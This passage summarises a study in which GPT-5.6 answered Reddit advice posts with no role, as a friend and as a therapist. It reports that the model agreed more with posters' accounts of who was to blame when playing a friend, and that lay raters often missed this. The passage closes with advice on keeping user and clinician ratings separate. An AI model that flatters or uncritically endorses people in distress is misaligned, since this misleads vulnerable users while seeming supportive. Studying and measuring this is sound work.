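Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 respond to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two model judges then checked the replies for nine behaviors, such as calling the poster's feelings understandable or agreeing with the poster about who was to blame. GPT-5.6 was more soothing in both roles than with no role. But it agreed more with the poster's account of events as a friend, while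 as a therapist it agreed less and offered other ways to see them.

Lay raters found the different roles about equally helpful and desirable. When two clinically trained annotators both judged that a reply endorsed the poster's account, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 60% of cases. The model judges agreed substantially with the trained annotators. A model judge given a narrow written criterion can therefore detect something that ordinary readers miss.

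The lay raters hadn't written the posts themselves. The people who had might have been even less likely to notice, since they presumably believed their own accounts, but Chi and colleagues didn't ask them.

A developer who collects ratings from both users and clinicians should keep them separate. If a user gives a reply 9 out of 10 for support and a clinician gives it 2 out of 10 for safety, the average of 5.5 hides both the user's approval and the clinician's concern. The separate scores show that people will probably come back for the reply and that the developer needs to make it safer.
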